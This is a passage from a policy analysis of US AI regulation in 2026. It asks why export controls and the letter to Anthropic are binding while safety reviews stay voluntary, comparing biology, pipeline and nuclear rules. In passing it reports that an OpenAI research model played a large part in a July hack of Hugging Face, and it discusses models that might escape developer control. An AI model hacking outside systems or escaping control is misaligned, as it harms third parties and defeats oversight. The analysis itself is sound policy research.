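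- The 30-day review comes with limits on employees' access to the model, storage in a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.
- It excludes open models and restricts nothing that their developers have already released.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. A review at that stage would miss problems with models that a company uses only internally, like the research model that played a large part in the July hack of Hugging Face.

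The exclusion of open models is odd for a security measure, because a foreign hacker can download an open model, strip out its safeguards and keep it forever. Kimi K2.7 had matched Fable 5 on the exploit that worried officials in June. The administration may have reasoned that Chinese developers would never submit their models to the National Security Agency, and that restricting American open models would leave users with only Chinese ones. Both points are partly persuasive, but they concern feasibility and competition rather than which models are most dangerous in an enemy's hands.

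The White House kept the framework private, and Semafor reported that some in the industry worry companies it didn't brief will stay out of the reviews as a result. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether developers could share those models with foreign governments during the review.

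### Is voluntary review licensing in practice?

Critics on both the left and the right think the voluntary reviews are in practice compulsory. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the letter to Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer, so companies can't freely refuse a review. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement "de facto licensing" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. The White House denied in June that it was overseeing models at all. Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite complaint, that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

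| Measure | Legal duty on the developer | Risk in refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | None | None stated |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Get a license before giving foreigners access | Fines, prison |
| Request to OpenAI, June | None | Possibly a similar letter |
| Review framework, August | None | Possibly a similar letter |

Kessler came close to confirming the critics' view. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. OpenAI's release also closely resembled licensing, since the company showed the government its model, limited the launch on request and waited for approval.

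But this arrangement differs from licensing in two ways. An ordinary license applicant knows the criteria and can usually challenge a refusal, while here the criteria are secret and the developer has no statutory right to a hearing. The threat is also weaker than a licensing law because it rests on a doubtful reading of export rules, and those rules cover only foreigners' access. Anthropic had to shut out Americans too because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' nationality. A developer that could verify nationality could obey a similar letter and keep serving its American customers, though it would still lose its foreign business.

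### What made the difference

The administration framed both measures as security, so that framing can't explain why only one was binding. The more obvious difference is in the government's legal powers. Congress had authorized the Commerce Department in 2018 to restrict exports, but no statute let officials require a safety test before a company released a model to Americans. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that, without broader safety rules, the department may have no option except one-off private letters.

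Security framing still mattered, because the department could use its export powers only by describing the danger as foreign. This made the letter a poor fit for the problem. It restricted people by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and it did not itself require Anthropic to repair the safeguard. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for mandatory outside testing for four dangers, including loss of control. If officials had feared that Fable 5 would act against its developer's wishes, with no foreign user involved, the rule on military intelligence would have given them little basis for acting.

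The comparison between the order and the letter is also imperfect. The order applied to the whole industry, which had weeks to lobby against it, while the letter applied only to Anthropic, which had no time to organize opposition. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This could mean that officials singled out Anthropic because they disliked it, or that they used compulsion only on a company that had refused a request, since OpenAI agreed two weeks later to limit its release of GPT-5.6 and never received such a letter.

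## Safety and security rules in biology, pipelines and nuclear power

Biology, pipelines and nuclear power have had both safety and security rules for decades, so they offer a longer record than AI does. In American biology, the security rules are stricter than the safety rules, which fits the claim about AI. The opposite happened with pipelines, whose operators had to obey federal safety rules for half a century before the government made any cybersecurity rule compulsory. The evidence from nuclear power is mixed, because states license their own reactors strictly but their treaties on both safety and security are weak.

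### Biology: grant conditions and criminal law

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that an altered microbe might escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance, although no such accident had happened. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines for containing such experiments.

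The NIH guidelines sort experiments by risk, and local biosafety committees oversee the work. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) explains that the riskiest experiments need approval from both NIH and the local committee before they start. One example is giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it. According to an NIH brochure, researchers at an institution that receives NIH money for research covered by the guidelines must comply even if their own projects have other funding.

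According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the agency can suspend or end grants for this research at an institution that breaks the guidelines, or require it to seek approval for every project. Universities depend on the money, so the guidelines are binding on them. A company that takes no federal funds can ignore the guidelines unless a local law requires compliance, as one has in Cambridge, Massachusetts, since 1977. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover private laboratories too, but passed none. Biologists lobbied against them, and the early fears about the research had begun to look exaggerated.

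Controls on dangerous pathogens developed differently. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a man with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by having the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulate transfers of listed pathogens, known as select agents. Laboratories that already had anthrax still didn't have to report it.

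In the fall of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to news organizations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed that October, made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justified. It also barred certain people, such as felons and most citizens of countries on the US terrorism list, from possessing select agents. Either offense carries up to ten years in prison. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then required everyone who held select agents to register, with up to five years in prison for those who didn't.

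The 2002 Act covers both companies and universities, no matter who pays for the research. People who handle the pathogens must pass an FBI background check. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, civil fines can reach $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. The program can also suspend a laboratory's work.

Much of this security law is about safety. The first regulations under the Act, published in the Federal Register (2002), required safety plans as well as security plans and aimed to prevent misuse "whether inadvertent or the result of terrorist acts". Under the U.S. Code, officials must consider the risk of accidental release along with theft and terrorism. In 2007 the CDC suspended select agent research at Texas A&M University after the university failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis in a laboratory.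 Although no attacker was involved, the university later paid a $1 million penalty under a law that Congress had passed to stop bioterrorism.

Biology therefore fits the claim, but the two cases differ in more than framing. Recombinant DNA had hurt nobody by 1976, while the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people within weeks. Many recombinant experiments are harmless, whereas the government lists select agents because they are dangerous. Biological safety also doesn't depend on grants alone, since workplace law, including a 1991 federal standard on pathogens in blood, covers some laboratory accidents.

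Congress also did not know who had sent the anthrax letters when it passed the Bioterrorism Act in 2002, but the deaths they caused were enough for it to act. The letters contained Islamist slogans, but the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legally. It first made that case publicly in 2008.

### Pipelines: binding safety, voluntary security

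On March 4, 1965, a gas pipeline exploded near Natchitoches, Louisiana, and killed 17 people. The U.S. Senate's *Safety of Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines* summarizes a 1966 federal report that counted 64 deaths and 2,294 failures on such pipelines over fifteen and a half years. That is about four deaths a year, so 17 in one explosion was unusual. In August 1968 Congress passed the Natural Gas Pipeline Safety Act, which gave the Department of Transportation two years to write minimum safety standards.

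In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Natural Gas Pipeline Safety Act*, Johnson (1968) described the Act as a victory for the American consumer and warned that aging pipes and growing cities would make disasters more likely. Nobody presented the Act as defense against an enemy. Congress extended similar rules to oil pipelines in 1979. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Explosion, Death, Reform* describes pipeline regulation as repeating the three steps in its title. For example, Congress doubled the maximum fines after an explosion in San Bruno, California, killed eight people in 2010.

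Federal pipeline safety rules now cover how companies design, build, operate and maintain pipelines. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration enforces them, relying on state inspectors for most of the network. It began 1,081 enforcement actions from 2020 through 2024 and proposed about $44 million in fines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOT's Federal Pipeline Safety Program* (2025). The maximum fine is $272,926 per violation, which a Senate bill would raise to $400,000, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *PIPELINE Safety Act Section by Section* (2026). A knowing and willful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

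A binding rule still depends on officials who want to enforce it. *Pipeline agency chief promises lawmakers more enforcement* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that penalties fell sharply in 2025, though the head of the pipeline agency told Congress that enforcement would return to normal in 2026.

Congress gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) authority over pipeline security in 2001, and in 2007 told the agency to issue regulations if it thought them appropriate. The agency instead published guidelines, which stated that they did "not impose requirements on any person or company" (National Security Archive, 2021). Presidents of both parties kept this arrangement. The agency and the industry argued that rules were unnecessary because companies already had voluntary security programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline*. The agency also said that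 cyber threats were emerging faster than the government could write regulations.

There was no shortage of warnings in those years. Parfomak and Jaikaran (2021), in *Pipeline Cybersecurity*, list several:

- In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security identified a campaign of intrusions into gas pipeline companies. Officials later blamed hackers working for the Chinese government and counted 23 targets.
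- In 2018 the department warned of Russian government hacking in the energy sector, and government auditors found serious weaknesses in the TSA's pipeline program.
- In 2019 the Director of National Intelligence warned that a cyberattack could shut a pipeline down for days or weeks.
- In early 2020 the department reported that an attack on a gas facility had led to a two-day shutdown.

The government had named hostile states and had the legal power to act, but security stayed voluntary.

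On May 8, 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had shut down its network, which carries gasoline and other fuels to the East Coast. Criminals had locked its office computers and demanded a ransom. The attack didn't reach the systems that run the pipeline, but the company feared it might. Drivers lined up for gasoline, and some stations ran out.

Nineteen days later the TSA issued its first mandatory cybersecurity directive. Companies had to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents within 12 hours and compare their defenses with the old voluntary guidelines within 30 days (TSA, *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators*, 2021). A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware.

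TSA could move this quickly because of a power it had held since 2001. Its *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* quotes the statute, which lets the agency skip public notice, comments and any cost-benefit analysis if it decides that a directive "must be issued immediately". A board of senior officials must ratify an emergency directive within 90 days, and it did so in July. The Commerce Department's exemption for chip controls works similarly.

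Acting quickly caused problems. After companies complained that the July directive was too rigid, the agency rewrote it in 2022 to set outcomes and let companies choose the methods. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the agency proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 but had not finished it by June 2026. In the meantime, the duties depended on directives that the agency had to keep renewing.

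These security duties are binding, but narrower than the safety rules. TSA applies them to about 100 of more than 2,200 operators, although those 100 carry 85 percent of the oil and gas (TSA, 2026). By the agency's estimates, a company spends about 800 hours a year updating its plans and records, which is little for a large business. The fines are also smaller, because the statute originally capped them at $10,000 per violation and inflation adjustments have raised the cap only modestly.

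Physical security of pipelines is an even closer comparison. The agency that issued the cyber directives has the same emergency power to require fences, guards and patrols, and these measures are also framed as protection against enemies. But Parfomak found in *Pipeline Physical Security* that they still rested on voluntary guidelines in 2023, two years after the cyber directives. No physical attack had caused a disruption like Colonial's, and that probably explains why only the cyber rules became binding.

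### Nuclear power: strict licenses and weak treaties

The United States regulated nuclear safety before it had a nuclear power industry. After the Second World War, Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear technology on national security grounds. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the monopoly by letting licensed private companies own reactors. To get a license, a company had to satisfy officials on both the "common defense and security" and the "health and safety of the public". The country's first full-scale nuclear power plant opened three years after the act passed.

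An American reactor operator can't load fuel without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine it more than $300,000 a day for each violation or take away its license. The operator has to show that the reactor is safe, and the commission can act before anyone is hurt. Opponents of AI licensing most want to avoid this kind of approval before release. But the nuclear industry never had the freedom to build reactors without a license, so licensing took nothing away from it, whereas AI developers would have to give up a freedom they already have.

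The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed nuclear plants, so it could respond quickly to both accidents and attacks. In 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it required better emergency plans. In February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks, it ordered every operating plant to strengthen its security.

Governments have been much less willing to accept such outside control. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, after Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, a guide from the UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency, lists 98 parties as of December 2025. Each party must have nuclear safety laws and a regulator, hold license holders responsible for safety and prepare for emergencies. The convention does not cover military reactors.

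Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each government reports about every three years on what it has done, answers written questions from the others and defends its report at a meeting. The countries in its group then agree on a review. The IAEA calls this process "non-coercive", and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* notes that the treaty has no provisions for verification. The treaty creates legal duties, but it is not a binding rule as defined here because it has no penalty.

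The IAEA says the reviews have made nuclear power safer because governments examine themselves and learn from each other. This is a plausible account of how the reviews could help, but it doesn't show that they have reduced accidents or improved plants. The IAEA also runs the convention's secretariat, so it isn't a neutral judge.

The 2011 Fukushima accident led Japan to change its law, but it did not lead other governments to accept a stronger treaty. Japan created a new regulator and made every reactor meet stricter standards before restarting. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require safer designs and upgrades to older plants, but the United States and others objected. In 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has similar aims but no legal force.

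Security treaties have similar weaknesses. A 1980 convention on the physical protection of nuclear material mainly covered international transport. In 2005 its parties agreed to an amendment that requires governments to protect nuclear facilities and material within their borders and to make sabotage a crime. Despite widespread fear of nuclear terrorism, it took until 2016 for the required two-thirds of parties to ratify the amendment. Like the safety convention, it excludes military facilities and relies on governments to enforce its terms at home. The parties held their first review conference under the amended treaty in March 2022, according to the disarmament site Hiroshima for Peace.

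The UN Security Council acted much faster. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. That April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to make it illegal for terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also protect related materials and control their export. Chapter VII of the UN Charter let the Council bind all members without ratification. Some governments complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature.

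Resolution 1540 and the 2005 amendment both responded largely to fear of terrorism. The resolution took effect at once, mainly because the Security Council already had the authority to bind states, while the amendment took eleven years. Even so, the resolution sets no penalty for a government that fails to comply. A committee collects reports and arranges help, and the Council would have to make a new decision to punish a government.

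Security framing mattered here in one respect, because the UN Security Council can use Chapter VII only for threats to international peace and security. A reactor with poor cooling pumps would be hard to present as such a threat, though Chernobyl showed that fallout from a reactor accident can cross borders.

### What came first

| Rules | Framing | What came first | Existing authority | Result |
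|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Safety | Scientists' warnings | NIH's control of its grants | Binding on institutions with NIH grants |
| Pathogen laws, 2001 and 2002 | Security | Anthrax letters | Rules on transfers only | Criminal penalties within months |
| Gas pipeline safety, 1968 | Safety | Fatal explosion | No comprehensive federal authority | Binding after three years |
| Pipeline cybersecurity, 2021 | Security | Gasoline shortage | Emergency power from 2001 | Binding after 19 days |
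| Pipeline physical security | Security | Warnings | The same emergency power | Voluntary as of 2023 |
| US reactor licensing, 1954 | Both | Government monopoly | Atomic law of 1946 | License required |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Safety | Two reactor accidents | None over states | Legal duties, no penalty |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Security | September 11, Khan's network | Security Council's powers | Legal duties, no set penalty |

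A visible shock and existing legal authority to act mattered at least as much as whether a rule was about safety or security. Warnings about an identified enemy did little for pipeline security in the twenty years before Colonial. Existing authority seems to have mainly affected how fast the government acted. It responded to Colonial in 19 days but took more than three years to respond to the far deadlier Natchitoches explosion, because Congress first had to pass a law.

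Neither a shock nor ready authority is always necessary or sufficient for binding rules. NIH acted before any disaster because it could attach conditions to its own grants. Congress made pathogen possession a crime within weeks of the first anthrax death, although existing law covered only transfers. After Fukushima, governments still refused to bind themselves. Shocks and ready authority better explain why a government regulates companies and researchers than why it accepts limits on itself.

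The reaction to OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face looks similar. The European Commission could use its enforcement powers to question developers within weeks, whereas the United States needed a new law to require a kill switch.

Three cases can't show how often this happens. They are useful because they contain both kinds of rule and turned out differently, but they aren't a random sample, and most of the evidence is American. "Shock" is also easy to define in hindsight. The 2020 attack on a gas facility stopped a pipeline for two days and led to no binding rule, and one could call it too small to be a shock simply because no rule followed. The Colonial attack is less open to this problem because it caused shortages that millions of people noticed before the TSA acted. Framing can also affect which events count as shocks, since officials treated Colonial, a crime committed for money, as a threat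 to national security.

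## Why security rules bind: the competing explanations

If securitization theory is right, chip controls are binding and federal safety pledges are voluntary because American officials and legislators accepted Chinese access to AI, but not misalignment, as a threat to the nation's survival. The history of regulating pathogens, pipelines and reactors suggests that disasters and existing legal powers matter at least as much as framing. For AI, there are five main alternative explanations, and some of them better explain the cases that securitization theory explains poorly.

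### The securitization argument, premise by premise

Applied to the United States, the argument has four premises:

1. When the people who hold the relevant powers accept something as an existential threat, they treat extraordinary measures against it as legitimate.
2. A binding duty on AI companies is an extraordinary measure, because industry can block it in ordinary times.
3. Officials and legislators accepted foreign access to advanced AI as an existential threat.
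4. They did not accept misalignment as one.

If all four are true, the government could bind companies that supply AI to foreigners but not companies whose models might escape control.

Even people who accept a threat may reject the measures that officials propose against it. Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods began in 2018 as a response to unfair trade, but his administration soon recast trade with China as a security matter. Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,016 Americans and ran an online experiment with another 1,015. Respondents who feared conflict with China, or thought a new Cold War had begun, were more likely to report that their support for the tariffs had fallen since 2018. Bulman argues that they saw trade as a way to prevent war. The finding relies on people's memories of their views three years earlier,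 and tariffs differ from chip controls. Fear of China has led other people to favor faster AI development at home, which requires no binding rule.

The idea that binding duties are extraordinary describes Congress better than it describes American law in general. Federal agencies license drugs and reactors without declaring an emergency, three states have passed binding laws on frontier models, and export licensing has been routine for decades. Fear of China also doesn't reliably overcome opposition in Congress. A chip bill justified that way failed in 2025, and others still had no final vote in early December 2026.

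The main evidence that officials saw foreign access to AI as an existential threat is that they restricted it, so using that belief to explain the restrictions would be circular. The US government later approved H200 sales to China for a quarter of the proceeds, which it would hardly have done if it thought Chinese access to advanced chips endangered the nation's survival. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on the restrictions as evidence. It argues that people seldom resist claims about abstract threats when they have no direct experience to contradict them. Few legislators have seen a Chinese military AI system, but most have probably used a chatbot that seemed harmless. This may be why warnings about foreign AI persuaded them more easily than warnings about American models.

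Polling casts doubt on the premise that Americans don't see misalignment as a serious threat. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure action on it. The true figure may be lower, because the institute favors regulation and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, but it would have to be much lower to fall short of a majority.

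A defender of the argument can reply that the enabling audience is the president and congressional leaders, not voters. In 2026 Trump called the danger a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves. This reply preserves the premise, but securitization theory does little to explain why those few people accepted one threat and not the other.

Officials also shared many beliefs with people who worry about losing control of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policymakers came to believe, after ChatGPT's release, that AI as capable as humans might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting there first. They worried more about who would control such AI than about whether anyone could control it.

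### Standing authority and judicial deference

Perhaps officials issue binding security rules because they already have the power to do so. On this explanation, Congress delegates broad security powers, officials can then act without another vote, and courts hesitate to stop them. The best evidence is in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, which exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does under the Export Controls Act from ordinary rulemaking and court review. The main exception is for penalties. A company gets a hearing before officials fine it, but not before they restrict what it can sell.

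Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported in June 2026 that, with Congress stalled, an administration that opposed AI regulation was influencing the industry through export controls, procurement and voluntary testing, with few published standards.

The Anthropic litigation shows how deference works. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess the defense secretary at all. The D.C. Circuit opinion lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former senior national security officials, former service secretaries and retired officers. Securitization theory has trouble explaining why the designation stood when much of the audience one would expect to judge a security threat rejected this one. It stood because a statute gave the secretary the decision.

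Deference has limits, however. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and ruled against the government under a different statute.

This explanation does not explain why Congress delegated export powers in 2018 but no comparable power over model safety. If fear of China was the reason, securitization still contributed to the later rules, by leading Congress to pass the statute that authorized them. Agencies may also leave their authority unused, as happened for two decades in pipeline security.

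### Who pays

Foreign buyers can't vote in American elections, so a rule that burdens them should meet less resistance than one that burdens the whole domestic industry. This fits the rules on foreign investors and the EU's AI Act, whose heaviest duties fall largely on American developers. Officials may also find it easier to bind a few companies than thousands.

The best-known account of how costs affect regulation, by the political scientist James Q. Wilson in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), undercuts the point about few companies. When a few companies bear a rule's costs and the whole public shares its benefits, the companies have a strong reason to organize against it, while members of the public have little reason to organize for it. Wilson thought such rules pass mainly when a scandal or a determined politician overcomes the opposition.

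By this reasoning, chip controls and frontier safety laws face the same obstacle, though the security rule probably cost domestic companies more. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion from one letter that stopped sales of its H20, far more than a developer is likely to spend on the reports that SB 53 requires. Nvidia lobbied against the controls and officials later relaxed them, so concentrated costs may explain the relaxation better than they explain the original rules. The argument about foreigners is stronger, but it doesn't explain why California passed SB 53, which binds several of the state's own largest companies.

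### What officials can count

Legislators may prefer to write binding rules where an inspector can recognize a violation, and many of those rules happen to concern security. A customs officer can count chips, and a court can establish whether an investor completed a deal, but nobody can yet measure alignment well enough for a regulator to set a reliable pass mark.

Compute thresholds allow a test of this explanation, because governments have used the same numbers in both kinds of rule:

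| Training compute above | Security rule | Rule at least partly about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | Americans must report investments in Chinese developers | Reporting duty in the 2023 US order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| 10²⁵ operations | Americans may not invest in Chinese developers | Duties on models with systemic risk in the EU's AI Act |
| 10²⁶ operations | License to export closed model weights, under the AI Diffusion Rule | Reporting duty in the 2023 US order; duties in SB 53 |

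Suppose a Chinese company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sells access to it in Europe. US Treasury rules bar Americans from investing in the company, and EU law presumes that the company must test the model for systemic risks and reduce them. The model is too small for SB 53 to cover. The EU and the US Treasury could both use 10²⁵ operations as a legal threshold without agreeing on what danger a model above it poses.

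Both kinds of rule use a threshold to determine who has duties, so difficulty in measuring who is covered can't explain why security rules bind and safety rules don't. The two kinds differ in how officials check compliance. An investor complies with the Treasury's ban by not investing, whereas an EU developer has to reduce systemic risk, and experts disagree about how much reduction is enough.

Legislators have written binding rules despite this problem. The EU passed general duties and had independent experts fill in the details later. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and an official can check publication without knowing how safe the model is. The difficulty of measuring safety therefore explains the form of SB 53 quite well, but it doesn't show that binding safety rules must wait for a good test of alignment.

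Chips are also harder to regulate with numerical limits than they seem. Nvidia twice designed products that fell just outside the limits. Compute has the same weakness as a measure of danger, since DeepSeek's V3 competed with leading American models but was trained with about a third of 10²⁵ operations.

### Rivalry

An export control weakens a competitor, while a duty to test models before release might slow a country's own developers. Fear of China could therefore lead members of Congress both to support the control and to oppose the duty. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts "safety", which implies vulnerability to a common risk, with "security", which implies an advantage to maximize. A government that already sees itself in a race would naturally prefer to talk about security, so on this explanation the framing is partly a result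 of the rivalry.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest account. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and documents that belief with statements by politicians and companies. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

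According to Abiri, this belief rests on three assumptions: a technological lead will last, regulation seriously slows development, and the lead does more for security than the oversight would have. Abiri disputes all three. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that a lead gained by skipping safety tests would soon disappear. But a politician could take the same figures to mean that even a short delay would let China overtake the United States, so the figures are unlikely to persuade someone who already believes in the race.

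The argument about a race with China seems to influence some voters. America's New Majority Project found that 66 percent of Americans preferred to limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred to allow it. Support for limits weakened when respondents considered that China might take the lead, but still only a minority favored rapid development. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent put speed first. If the race with China explains Congress's reluctance, it does so mainly by influencing politicians and companies.

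Rivalry doesn't easily explain why the United States allowed sales of much stronger chips to China. Officials argued that the sales would strengthen American technology, but if rivalry can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it can't predict which a government will choose. Rivalry also hasn't stopped China from imposing strict duties on its own developers. Abiri reads China's 2023 rules as a partial retreat because the final version dropped the draft's blanket licensing, but the remaining filing system is still demanding.

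### Defense bills and committees

Security rules also have an easier route through Congress, because they fit into the annual defense bill (NDAA). A member who dislikes one of them has to weigh that objection against the rest of the bill.

Established congressional committees also oversee export controls. Under the U.S. Code, the president must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before changing the export regulations and explain the reasons for the change. Members of these committees have a continuing reason to follow the subject and write bills about it. No committee has a comparable role in frontier model safety, and the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees at once.

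However, the defense bill only helps measures that congressional leaders allow into it. They kept outbound investment rules out in 2023, and the attempt to attach a halt to state AI laws also failed. The clearest evidence against this explanation is that Congress has not enacted binding limits on military AI, even though the defense bill would be the obvious place for them.

### What each explanation predicts

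The table compares each explanation with six cases. "Unclear" means that the explanation gives no firm prediction.

| Case | Securitization | Standing authority | Who pays | What officials can count | Rivalry | Defense bills and committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rules of 2022 and 2023 | Binding: hit | Binding: hit | Binding, as foreigners pay: hit | Binding: hit | Binding: hit | Binding, through the 2018 Act: hit |
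| Relaxation of the chip rules | Controls stay while officials cite the threat: miss | Quick reversals are easy: hit | Unclear | No change, as chips are still countable: miss | No stronger chips for a rival: miss | Unclear |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Binding: hit | Binding: hit | Binding, as one company and its foreign users pay: hit | No rule without an agreed test: miss | Unclear | Unclear |
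| EU's AI Act | Voluntary safety measures: miss | Unclear | Binding, as mostly foreign companies pay: hit | No duties before standards exist: miss | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 53 | Voluntary safety measures: miss | Unclear | Local industry blocks it: miss | A duty to disclose: hit | California protects its leading developers: miss | Unclear |
| No binding limits on military AI | State keeps its freedom: hit | No outside regulator: hit | State avoids costs to itself: hit | No limits, as human judgment is hard to measure: hit | No limits: hit | Limits in a defense bill: miss |

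All six explanations predict the chip rules, the best-known example of a binding security rule, so the rules' existence can't help us choose between the explanations. Their relaxation is more informative. The standing authority explanation fits it best, though it doesn't predict whether officials will tighten or relax rules. In this case, lobbying and the president's preferences probably led them to relax the rules.

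The June letter supports the securitization explanation less than it appears to, because the administration framed the voluntary order ten days earlier in much the same way. Legal authority explains why only the letter was compulsory. But who bears the burden of the rules explains the response to the EU's AI Act better than legal authority does. The member states that objected most to duties on general-purpose models included France and Germany, which had promising developers of their own.

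Counting correct predictions is a poor way to rank the explanations. An explanation that makes few predictions has few chances to be wrong, and standing authority gives no firm prediction for the EU's AI Act or SB 53, two of the most important binding rules on frontier models. Whether a prediction counts as correct is also a judgment by someone who knows how the case ended. A visible disaster mattered a great deal for pipeline rules but explains little here, because no AI catastrophe came before the chip rules, the AI Act or SB 53.

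Several of these explanations may work together. Fear of China helped Congress pass the 2018 Act as part of the defense bill, and the Act gave officials authority they can use when they describe a danger as a threat to national security. Framing would then matter when Congress grants a power and again when an official invokes it. Between those two points, officials wouldn't need to persuade anyone that the nation's survival was at stake.

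### Evidence from surveys and official texts

Researchers could test framing directly by describing the same binding AI rule to two randomly assigned groups, to one as protection against foreign enemies and to the other as protection against uncontrollable AI systems. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from polls with differently worded questions about similar rules.

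In its June poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters separately about mandatory safety testing before release and about national security testing by the federal government. Voters supported safety testing by 71 percent to 13 and national security testing by 59 percent to 23. Even among Republicans, the more hawkish party, more supported safety testing (72 percent) than national security testing (65 percent). The two questions differed in more than framing, and the margin of error was 4.2 points, but the result gives no sign that voters need a national security rationale before they accept binding rules.

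Chip controls are popular too, but no more so. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports 66 percent support for the AI OVERWATCH Act, 63 percent for the MATCH Act and 60 percent for the Chip Security Act.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a stronger design. In December 2025 they showed pairs of invented regulatory proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so comparing how often people chose proposals with and without a feature measures its effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect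 of the other two features.

This experiment contrasted safety with innovation, so it can't show whether a security framing would have done better. It did cover AI in warfare, workplaces and policing, and people preferred safety about as strongly in all three. Respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others. If legislators resemble them, surveys of the public may overstate how receptive Congress is to safety arguments.

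An older experiment did vary national security messages, but it asked about military spending and cooperation. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that researchers gave some Americans a message about staying ahead of China and others a warning that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The message about staying ahead changed opinions little, while the warning reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27 percent. A similar warning that appealed to humanity's common interest also had little effect, so the danger described does not fully explain the result.

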